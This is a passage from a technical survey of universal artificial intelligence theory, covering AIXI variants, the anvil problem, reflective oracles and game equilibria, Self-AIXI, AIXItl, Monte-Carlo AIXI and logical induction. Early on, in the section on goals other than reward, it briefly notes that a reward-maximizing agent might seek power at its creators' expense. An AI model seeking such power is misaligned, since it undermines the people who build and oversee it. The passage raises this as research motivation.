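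A defender can say that optimality relative to a prior is all anyone should want. Statisticians often call the best strategy for a slot machine with unknown odds "optimal" when they mean optimal for someone who starts with a particular prior, and Hutter had already suggested regarding AIXI in the same way. By this standard, however, a dogmatic AIXI is just as optimal as any other. The claim about ideals can still be stated briefly, but without a reason to prefer one universal Turing machine, it reduces to "give every computable environment some weight and maximize expected reward", which is expected utility theory with a very broad set of hypotheses.

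### Goals other than reward

AIXI's only goal is to maximize its reward. This may be dangerous, since such an agent might seek power at its creators' expense however they set the rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites an argument for this and generalizes AIXI to pursue other goals by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over the whole history of actions and percepts.

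They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have almost no effect on it. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose pressing a button for the first time at step t brings a utility of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press it at some point, but pressing it one step later is always better.

The generalization also requires a decision about how to treat programs that stop producing output. As in Solomonoff's prior, these programs make the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to less than one. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose instead that it represents ignorance about what comes next, and that the agent should judge each policy by the worst possible assignment of the missing probability.

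The interpretation can change what the agent ought to do. In one of their examples, the agent can take action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. If the gap means death, the agent gets no further reward, so always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If the gap means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward for every missing step. The lowest reward here is 1, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy.

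The two interpretations agree if the lowest possible reward is zero, as most work on AIXI assumes. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's real chance of dying. They also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Their equation is about as short as the original, but it also requires choosing a utility function, a choice that utility theory leaves open.

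### The anvil problem

In AIXI's equation, programs compute the environment's percepts, but the maximization that selects actions is outside every program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call such agents *dualistic* because the theory treats them as made of different stuff from the world they act on.

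A real AI system is a physical object that an anvil could crush, but AIXI has no hypothesis in which this is true of itself. It can consider a program that simulates a room containing a robot and sends a dark screen and no reward after an anvil lands on the robot. Even then, the equation takes a maximum over actions at every later step, so AIXI's plans assume that it will keep choosing the best action until step m. If it had no evidence about what happens after an anvil falls, it might drop one on its own processor to find out, which is known as the *anvil problem*.

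One proposal is to keep AIXI's hypotheses unchanged and use rewards to teach it to avoid damage. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that punishment comes too late once an anvil has landed on the robot. A trainer could punish near misses instead. AIXI might then favour a program that gives no reward whenever the robot's casing breaks, and it would avoid anvils without ever representing the robot as itself. The wiki page *anvil problem* also mentions an argument that carefully redefining how AIXI treats actions its own policy would not have chosen may solve the problem in practice.

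Damage that leaves the robot running is harder to deal with. Someone who plans to have ten drinks and then drive home carefully is assuming that his judgement will be as good after the drinks as it is now. AIXI always plans like this. If radiation would corrupt its processor and make it choose badly later, AIXI would still evaluate those later steps as if it were going to choose perfectly. A trainer could punish AIXI for going near the radiation, but its hypotheses still wouldn't include the reason for the punishment.

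An obvious repair is to treat the agent's actions as part of the data, so that a single program can explain both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this version *joint AIXI*. They show that its predictions can go wrong even when each percept just repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to a matching percept does not converge to 1. These sequences are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in practice. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1, as Solomonoff did, lets it eventually learn any deterministic environment that a program can compute.

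AIXI is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is an environment that some program can generate, perhaps with the help of random bits, and no such program can generate AIXI's choices. A world that contains AIXI is therefore not, in general, among the worlds that AIXI considers. The convergence of its predictions depends on the true environment having a weight above zero, and here it may have none. The same problem arises when the world contains a second AIXI. If two of them played rock-paper-scissors, neither would have a hypothesis that included its opponent.

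## Reflective oracles: agents that can reason about their equals

Game theory has its own version of the problem that two AIXIs face when they try to predict each other. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked how players who start out not knowing each other's strategies could reach one. In their model, players repeat the same game forever, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always do what they expect to be best. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, as long as each gave the others' actual strategies a probability above zero from the start, a condition they called a *grain of truth*.

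The condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on everything she considers possible, and that strategy must in turn be something the other players consider possible. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who are unsure which strategy in the set they face.

### Sets that contain their own best replies

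*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that works. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play it forever, and consider the policies that cooperate until some round t or until the opponent defects, then defect forever, along with the policy that never defects first. A player who believes that her opponent follows one of these policies does best to cooperate until a defection seems close enough, then defect forever. Whatever probabilities she gives the policies, her best response is also one of them.

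The set stops working if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Every policy in the larger set answers a defection with a defection. But a player who has just defected and thinks her opponent is playing tit for tat may do better to cooperate from then on, accepting one round of retaliation, and no policy in the set does this.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding the missing policy can leave another one missing. If we add Ann's best policy to the set that Bob considers, Bob's beliefs change, so his best policy may change to one that Ann hasn't considered. If we add that policy to Ann's set, her best policy may change too. Including all policies would avoid this problem, but there are so many that no prior can give every one a probability above zero.

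The set of all computable strategies is small enough to put a prior over, but the best reply to such a prior is generally not computable. Giving every program a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will halt, doesn't solve this, because the set then includes programs that use the oracle, and predicting those takes a stronger one. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything in its hypotheses, so those hypotheses can't include agents of equal power.

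### An oracle for programs that use the oracle

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. The programs can toss coins, so their outputs have probabilities. A question consists of a program T, an input x and a number p, and it asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

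- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the answer is no.
- In any other case, the oracle may answer yes, no, or at random with fixed odds.

If T always halts, the third rule applies only when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p. If T sometimes runs forever, the rule can apply over a range of p. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never halts with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5, but the rules don't determine its answer in between. In the original definition, the answers switch from yes to no at a single value in that range, say 0.4. We can find this value by asking about p = 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, halving the range each time. We can then treat T as a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability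 0.6. The oracle has divided the 0.2 probability of never halting between the two outputs, whereas Solomonoff's prior leaves that probability missing.

The third rule also prevents a paradox. A program can obtain its own source code, so someone can write a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle were certain to answer yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. A certain no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1.

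Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability a, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, and the first rule requires a to be 1. If a is above 1/2, the second rule requires a to be 0. So a must be 1/2, in which case the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and the third rule allows a random answer.

The probability that the oracle answers yes depends on the question. If the program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above 0.9, and again does the opposite of the answer, the oracle has to answer yes 10% of the time.

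### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle's answers to some questions affect the correct answers to others, so it isn't obvious that it can follow the rules for all questions at once. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point argument to prove that it can. Any list of odds for the oracle's answers, with one entry for every possible question, determines the probabilities that each program outputs 0 and 1. The rules then determine which odds would be correct given those probabilities. A reflective oracle is a list whose own odds are correct given the probabilities it produces.

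We can graph this for the contrary program with a threshold of 1/2, putting the oracle's probability of answering yes on the horizontal axis and the correct probability on the vertical axis. The correct probability is 1 to the left of 1/2 and 0 to the right. At 1/2, every probability from 0 to 1 is correct, so a vertical line joins the two levels. This line crosses the diagonal, where the actual and correct probabilities are equal, at (1/2, 1/2). If the oracle could not randomize, only the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) would remain, and neither is on the diagonal.

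A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees such a crossing for any finite number of questions, provided that the correct odds always form an unbroken range and the graph includes its own edges. John Nash used the same theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. The list of odds here is infinite, so the proof needs a version of the theorem for infinitely many dimensions. The proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't give a way to find one.

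### Matching pennies

The oracle's odds can also serve as the players' strategies, which strengthens the link with Nash's theorem. In *matching pennies*, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. If either player's choice is predictable, the other can exploit it, so the only equilibrium is for each to show heads with probability one half.

Suppose each player is a program with access to the same reflective oracle. Ann asks the oracle whether Bob will show heads with probability above 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Bob asks the same about Ann, but shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If Bob were more likely to show heads, the oracle would have to answer yes to Ann, and she would always show heads. It would then have to answer yes to Bob, and he would always show tails, which is a contradiction.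 Assuming that Bob is more likely to show tails leads to a contradiction in the same way, so he must show heads exactly half the time. Ann must as well, since otherwise Bob would get a definite answer and always make the same choice.

Each program does what the oracle indicates is best, and all the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. This also works when the equilibrium probabilities are not all 1/2. Suppose Ann wins 3 for two heads and 1 for two tails, while Bob still wins 1 whenever the coins differ. Heads is now better for Ann if Bob shows heads with probability above 1/4, so her program asks the oracle about that threshold instead. By the same reasoning as before, Bob shows heads with probability 1/4 and Ann with probability 1/2, which is again the equilibrium.

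### Approximating the oracle

The proof that reflective oracles exist did not show whether a computer could approximate one. Leike and colleagues described a search that converges to a reflective oracle, which proves that at least one is limit computable.

At stage k, the search covers only the first k questions on a fixed list, rounds the odds to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs each program for at most k steps. With these limits, it can check in finite time whether a set of odds breaks any rules. If it finds a set that breaks none, it goes on to stage k + 1 and looks for more precise odds that closely match that set. If there are none, it goes back and tries a different set. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search eventually stops changing its choice at that stage. The earlier existence proof guarantees that it never runs out of options. However, someone watching the search can't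 tell in general whether it will go back again.

We can't solve the halting problem by asking such an oracle about a program that runs another program and outputs 1 when that one halts. If the other program halts, the oracle must answer yes. But if the other program never halts, the oracle may answer anything, including yes, so a yes doesn't tell us whether the program halts.

Leike and colleagues proved that no program can decide halting by using their oracle, whatever questions it asks. If a program could, it could also calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes to any question to within 1/3, because the oracle is limit computable. Someone could then write a program that calculates this probability for a question about itself and does the opposite of the likelier answer. This program's output is certain because it calculates the probability instead of receiving a random answer,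 as the earlier contrary program did. The oracle's answer must then be certain too, but the program does the opposite of that answer, which is a contradiction.

### Agents among their own hypotheses

With a reflective oracle, an agent like AIXI can be one of its own hypotheses. Leike and colleagues define an agent whose hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can produce. The agent predicts using a weighted average of these environments, and this average is also an environment that such a program can produce.

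The agent also uses the oracle to choose actions. In an example from the previous section, one action was worth 0.44 and another 0.40. The agent can write a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.44 − 0.40 + 1)/2 = 0.52 and ask the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is yes, so the agent takes the better action. If the values were swapped, the probability would be 0.48 and the answer would be no. If they were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle could answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

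The agent couldn't compare the two values by calculating them to more and more decimal places, because if they were equal, the calculation would never show that they are. In matching pennies, both actions have exactly the same value at equilibrium, so a method that couldn't handle ties would fail there and in other games where players need to be unpredictable.

A program with the oracle can therefore carry out the agent's policy. When there are two agents of this kind, each one's hypotheses include a world that contains the other. The hypothesis class also includes every computable policy, so the agents can learn to predict simpler opponents. If the agents already know the game and one another's policies, each can follow a policy that is the best reply to all the others. These policies form a Nash equilibrium in which each agent would also respond well in situations that never come up.

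### Learning a game nobody has explained

Leike and colleagues use matching pennies to show that agents that know neither the game nor the other players' policies need more than a grain of truth. Suppose Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Bob always shows heads. Ann wins two-thirds of the rounds, but she could win them all by always showing heads, and Bob could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads.

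Yet both can be Bayesian agents of the kind just described. Each has a dogmatic prior for its current policy, like the one that kept AIXI pressing the left button. Ann and Bob learn to predict what happens under their current policies, but each expects to get nothing if it changes policy, and neither ever tests this. They never approach an equilibrium, even though each assigned the truth some probability at the start.

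*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, avoids this. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. It then updates its probabilities and picks again. If the agent gives a new action a 1% chance of being better than the familiar one, as AIXI did in the previous section, it will try the new action after about a hundred picks on average.

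The agent has to keep acting on each hypothesis long enough for a plan to produce its reward. Leike and colleagues use a period that covers all but a small fraction of the remaining discounted reward. If each step's reward counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the next 459 steps cover all but 1%.

They proved that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over this class of environments, the probability that an agent could gain more than a given margin by switching policies while the others keep theirs approaches zero over time, however small the margin. This holds in any computable game, including cooperative games and ones that never repeat the same situation. The agents don't need to know the rules or even that other players exist.

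Like the optimality standards in the previous section, the theorem compares each agent only with the best it can still do, so two players who have both fallen into traps count as being in equilibrium. An agent using Thompson sampling finds out whether a danger is real by risking it. The agents also learn little about situations they never reach, so their policies may be poor responses to the other players in those situations.

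### Bayesian players who know the game

The 2016 result didn't fully answer Kalai and Lehrer's question, which was about plain Bayesian players in a known game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, supplied the missing proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They say the earlier paper neither stated nor proved this part fully correctly.

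In their setting, each player knows her own payoffs and sees the others' moves, but not their strategies. Each treats every opponent as following a strategy that gives some weight to every strategy a program with the oracle could follow. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a strategy and show that a program with the oracle could follow it too. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, and the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, players who care very little about future rounds each end up showing heads about half the time.

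This is surprising, because a Bayesian player never has a positive reason to randomize. If heads looks even slightly better, she shows heads. If she notices that her opponent usually plays rock, she should play paper, even though game theory textbooks recommend choosing at random. According to the theorem, the players reach equilibrium by learning to predict each other until none of them can exploit the others.

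Earlier theorems had suggested that this was impossible. John Nachbar proved that in games like matching pennies, no set of policies meets four conditions together:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a policy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every random policy in the set, some deterministic policy in the set only takes actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability.
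- Every player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

The policies that use a reflective oracle violate the condition about deterministic policies. One of them asks the oracle, at step t, what the t-th program on a list of all programs will do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the set is on that list. If a deterministic policy is the 500th program, the contrary policy gives its action probability zero at step 500.

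Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument. If we add a tiny random amount to every payoff, heads and tails will almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players won't randomize. The players must then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the argument would fail even if it did, because the oracle assigns the missing probability of programs that never halt, and this can shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

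The reply works, but it shows how much the result depends on the oracle. The players' beliefs can balance because the oracle has adjusted them, and it need not base those adjustments on evidence or simplicity.

Weighting hypotheses by simplicity is also a problem for Thompson sampling. The sampler has to pick one hypothesis, so the weights must add up to 1 and a program must be able to calculate them to any precision. Solomonoff-style weights meet neither condition, and an agent that tried to sample from them might never finish picking. Wyeth and colleagues therefore prove their version for other priors, such as one that lists the programs and gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

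### Agents that predict their own actions

In 2023, Elliot Catt and several colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, an agent that predicts its own later actions much as it predicts its environment, whereas AIXI assumes that its later actions will be the best ones. Given those predictions, Self-AIXI picks the current action with the highest expected reward. People reason similarly when they decide whether to buy a gym membership by predicting how often they will go from how often they have gone in the past.

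The theory of Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's own policy was among those it considered when predicting itself, but gave no interesting set of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the policies programs can compute with a reflective oracle form such a set.

Catt and his colleagues had also argued that Self-AIXI would eventually act as well as AIXI if a certain condition held, and they conjectured that this condition would hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some choices of universal machine, an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead and then relies on self-prediction never learns to act as well as it could, judged by its own beliefs.

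An agent's predictions about its own actions can keep it from a larger reward. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and gets 0.5 per step if it stays where it is, for a total of 5. If it instead walks down a corridor, it gets nothing for two steps and then 1 per step, for a total of 8. But it predicts, with 99% confidence, that it will turn back after one step. Returning takes another step without reward, which would leave it with a total of 4. The first step into the corridor is then worth 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 8 = 4.04, so the agent stays where it is and never finds out whether it would have turned back. Planning two steps ahead solves the problem for this corridor but not for a longer one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents can avoid such failures, by the standard of their own beliefs, if they plan further and further ahead as time passes.

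Their own agents go further than Self-AIXI, which keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Each hypothesis these agents consider is a single program for a whole universe, which produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what others will do.

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against what may be a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will make the same choice, whatever it chooses, then cooperating has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The agent therefore cooperates, although both would defect in a Nash equilibrium. Many decision theorists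 reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the agent is part of the universe it acts on, so it has no reason to ignore what its choice indicates about similar agents.

They also argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours such beliefs. Two unrelated agents whose programs are each 1,000 bits long take about 2,000 bits to describe, while two copies of one such agent take slightly more than 1,000. They prove that, for any universal machine, a Solomonoff prior treats some agents and environments as strongly related. An agent can't infer from this result how similar it is to the player it actually faces.

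The agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. This is a weak standard, because for any deterministic policy and environment, some dogmatic prior makes that policy optimal according to the agent's beliefs. Under such a prior, the agent would take any departure from the policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward.

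The universe hypotheses also need an oracle, since they include universes that contain other such agents. A reflective oracle would work, but Meulemans and colleagues dislike that it can fill in missing probability arbitrarily. Their alternative, which they prove exists, is the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that averages over all programs that may consult the predictor itself, within a limit on queries. The table compares the two.

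| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Does program T output 1 with probability above p? | Does the average over all programs give the next bit a probability above p? |
| Programs that never halt | The oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1 | Their missing probability stays missing |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
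| Queries | No limit | A limit that each program sets in advance for each bit |
| Planning | Exact, even with no last step | Approximate, but improving over time |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original idea, but it can't describe agents that start from different priors, as agents with different designers might.

### Which oracle?

Many reflective oracles exist, and the definition does not single one out. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each asks the oracle whether the other will keep left with probability above 1/2, and keeps left if the answer is yes. One reflective oracle makes both drivers keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third answers each question at random, so that they collide half the time. All three outcomes are Nash equilibria, so a reflective oracle ensures that the drivers'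 expectations are consistent but does not ensure that they pass safely.

Some reflective oracles are also much stranger than the one Leike and colleagues constructed. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. The limit computable oracle that Leike and colleagues built can't decide halting, but another reflective oracle could encode which programs halt in its replies about programs that never do. Reflective oracles therefore aren't unique, and Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether their inductor is unique for a given prior.

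All the agents in a game must use the same oracle. If one driver used an oracle that selects driving on the left and the other used one that selects the right, each would be confidently wrong about the other. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify this assumption for people in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. A shared culture does settle which side of the road people drive on, but through a history that the theory leaves out. In the theory, the oracle fixes the agents' expectations of each other before they meet. Meulemans and colleagues leave to future work the search for agents that could reach consistent expectations without an oracle fixing them in advance.

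None of these papers gives an account of damage to the agent. Leike and colleagues' agents still choose their actions from outside the environment, as AIXI does, so the anvil problem remains. A universe hypothesis can at least describe an agent whose choices become random after an anvil hits its processor. Meulemans and colleagues also suggest treating the missing probability as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. But they don't work out how an agent should protect its hardware, and they list safe self-modification as an open problem.

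The agents also need unlimited computation. Even with a limit computable oracle, an agent that has to act now can't know whether the oracle's current answer is close to the final one. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation, such as a neural network that predicts both actions and percepts, would lose the grain of truth. How much this would worsen its predictions is an open question.

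## Whether a simple theory survives limits on computation

Every agent described so far needs more computation than any machine could supply. This doesn't undermine the claim about ideals, but the claim about limited reasoners requires a short account of how to do well with fixed time and memory. Legg's theorem rules out a short program that learns every sequence up to a high complexity, so a short theory would have to have a weaker guarantee. Some researchers have looked for such a theory by scaling AIXI down until it runs on a computer, and others have developed new theories that include the limits from the start.

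### AIXI with a time limit

One way to reduce the computation AIXI needs is to consider only hypotheses with short, fast programs, while still searching every possible future. Hutter considered this and thought it useless in practice. In chess, such an agent would outplay anyone who runs plain minimax for a given time, but plain minimax plays very poorly when given a reasonable amount of time.

His alternative, *AIXItl*, searches over agents instead of hypotheses. It considers programs that are at most l bits long and take at most time t to choose each action. At every step, each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

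A program could be selected because it overstates its expected reward. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if a proof of limited length shows that it never reports more than its expected reward under AIXI's prior. To find these programs, AIXItl first generates every string of the permitted length and checks whether it is a valid proof of this kind. Hutter proved that the expected reward AIXItl reports is always at least as high as that reported by any program within the limits.

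At each step, AIXItl may have to run about 2ˡ programs for time t each. If l is 20 and t is a millisecond, a step takes about 17 minutes, and a 20-bit program can do hardly anything. If l is 100, which is about 12 characters of text, a step takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ years. Checking the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program, and each extra bit doubles the number of strings to check.

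AIXItl's own program is short because it consists only of this procedure and the three limits, and even a limit of a million takes only 20 bits to write down. But the procedure includes nothing about what makes a program good, so it has to try every program within the limits. It also gives no credit for quality that can't be proved. If nobody can prove how much reward a superb chess network earns, the network's claim must be zero, and AIXItl will choose a mediocre program with a provable claim of 0.1 instead.

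### AIXI on a workstation

AIXI predicts with a mixture of hypotheses and plans by searching through possible futures. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced both parts with methods that need much less computation, and the resulting agent ran on a workstation of the time.

Their hypotheses are *context trees*, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. For each pattern of recent bits, or context, a tree counts how often 0 and 1 have followed it and applies Carnap's rule with λ = 1 to the counts. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a conference paper on the same design, notes that larger trees get less weight, much as longer programs do in AIXI.

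If a tree can use at most one previous bit, there are only two trees, one that uses no previous bits and one that uses the last bit. Each starts with a weight of 1/2. If the data alternate between 0 and 1, the tree that uses the last bit has about 99% of the weight after eight bits.

There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and the agent's trees could look back as far as 96 bits. The agent can still calculate the exact weighted average over all its trees because they share branches. For any context, the mixture's probability for the data is the average of the probability from that context's own counts and the product of the mixture's probabilities for the two contexts that look back one bit further. A new bit changes only the contexts that match the recent past, so the computation per bit grows in proportion to the depth of the trees, not their number.

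The agent plans by using its mixture to simulate possible futures, usually 500 per decision during learning. It more often tries actions that did well in earlier simulations, and its estimates approach the exact values as the number of simulations grows. It looked between 2 and 12 steps ahead, depending on the task. This horizon is often too short to show the value of gathering information, so the designers made the agent take some random actions while it was learning.

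Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks. On the eight smaller ones, it did at least as well as two rival learning programs and came close to the best possible score. The table shows what the agent needed for four of them.

| Task | Steps of experience | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|
| Find the goal in a row of four identical-looking cells | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Listen for a tiger, then open one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 |
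| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 |
| Poker with a three-card deck | 5,000,000 | 0.1 |

Most of these tasks tested prediction more than planning. A simpler planner, which compared only the average result of each first action, did about as well on most of them. The exception was a version of the tiger task in which the agent had to listen while sitting and then stand up before opening a door. On that task, the full planner averaged 3.97 points per step and the simpler one averaged −0.97.

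The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Each step took up 26 bits, so 96 bits of context covered fewer than four steps, which may be why the agent sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

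Veness and colleagues acknowledged that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. Their argument that its average reward approaches the best possible also covered only worlds without traps. In 2015, a DeepMind team that included Veness and his co-author David Silver published a system that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image. It used a neural network instead of the context trees and did not plan ahead.

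The 2009 agent took from AIXI the plan of weighting hypotheses by simplicity and then searching. Its method for averaging over context trees came from data compression, and its designers set the depth, the horizon and the rate of exploration separately for each task. Still, the averaging method is a small success for the claim about limited reasoners, because it is a short rule that a computer can follow exactly and quickly, although it covers only worlds where the recent past is enough to predict what comes next.

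### A market in mathematical statements

Limited computation also leaves people uncertain about mathematics, which probability theory rules out because it requires logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the Dutch book standard. It requires only that no bookmaker with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit a reasoner's beliefs.

An imaginary market opens once a day and sells shares in mathematical statements. A share pays 1 if its statement is true, and the reasoner must buy or sell it at a price equal to her probability for the statement. A separate theorem prover publishes new theorems every day. A *trader* is a program that produces a rule each day for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

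A trader exploits the market if its possible gains have no limit but its possible losses do. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying a share every day, because each share bought after the theorem prover publishes the statement brings a guaranteed profit of 0.50. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a *logical inductor* is any computable series of prices that meets it.

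Many theorems follow from this criterion. One is that if an efficient program can write out a list of provable statements, one per day, a logical inductor's price for the nth statement on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs take far longer to find. If the price kept falling below 0.95, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 0.05. Suppose, for example, that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Eventually, the inductor will assign a price near 1 to the statement that the output for each new input is 0, 1 or 2, long before anyone could run the program on that input.

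Another theorem shows that if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10% as n grows. If it stayed at 20%, a trader could keep profiting by selling shares at 0.20 that pay out 0.10 on average. The probability axioms forbid a credence of 10% here, even though it seems sensible.

Both theorems are about the long run, so they guarantee nothing about a particular digit on a particular day. An inductor would still be an inductor even if its first million days of prices were arbitrary.

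Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute such prices:

1. List every efficient trader by pairing every program with every permitted time limit. A program that runs over its limit makes no trade that day.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scale down any trade that could lose more than the copy's budget.
3. Combine all the copies into one trading firm. The kth trader with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b) and starts trading on day k. The copies can lose at most 2 altogether, so if any one of them could exploit the market, the firm could too.
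4. On day n, search for prices at which the firm's trades cannot gain more than 2⁻ⁿ, whichever statements turn out to be true. The firm's total profit then never exceeds 1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

The weights resemble Solomonoff's, with traders in place of hypotheses. The search in step 4 always succeeds because each trader's orders must change continuously with the price. If the firm would buy shares in a statement at 0.60 and sell them at 0.80, it would do neither at some price in between. If it would buy at every price, the market sets the price at 1, where buying can't bring a profit. A fixed-point theorem extends this to all the statements at once, as Kakutani's theorem did for reflective oracles.

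The procedure is far too slow to use. Step 4 tries one list of prices after another, and even if prices are limited to whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ possible lists for ten statements. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

A cleverer search would help only up to a point, because a logical inductor can't be as fast as the traders it has to withstand. Suppose an efficient program could compute its prices, and consider the statement "the price of this statement on day n is below 0.50". A trader could compute the price in advance, then buy if it is below 0.50 and sell if it isn't. The trader would be right every time and gain at least 0.50 per share. In a logical inductor, the price of such statements gets so close to 0.50 that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below.

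*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, presents it as a partial solution. The criterion can be stated in one sentence and has consequences that nobody built into it. But it doesn't help a mathematician with an hour to spare choose which conjecture to think about, and the algorithm doesn't make that kind of choice either.

### The best program for a given machine

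Neither AIXItl nor a logical inductor accounts for the computation it uses. A machine that can run AIXItl for 17 minutes per step could use that time to run other programs, and some of those would probably do better. Under Russell and Subramanian's standard, bounded optimality, the optimal program is the one that does best on a given machine and its tasks. This standard accounts for all the effects of a program's computation, including delays.

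This definition is short because it leaves the machine and the tasks unspecified. Its solutions can be long, and they can change abruptly when the machine or the tasks change. Suppose the task is to give the digit at a randomly chosen position in the first 1,000 digits of π. If the machine has little room for a program but plenty of time, the best program is a short one that calculates π. If it has only enough time to look up a stored digit, the best program is a table of all 1,000 digits, which takes up about 3,300 bits. If it also has room for only 1,000 bits, the best program stores about 300 digits and guesses the rest. If some positions are chosen more often than others, it should store the digits at those positions.

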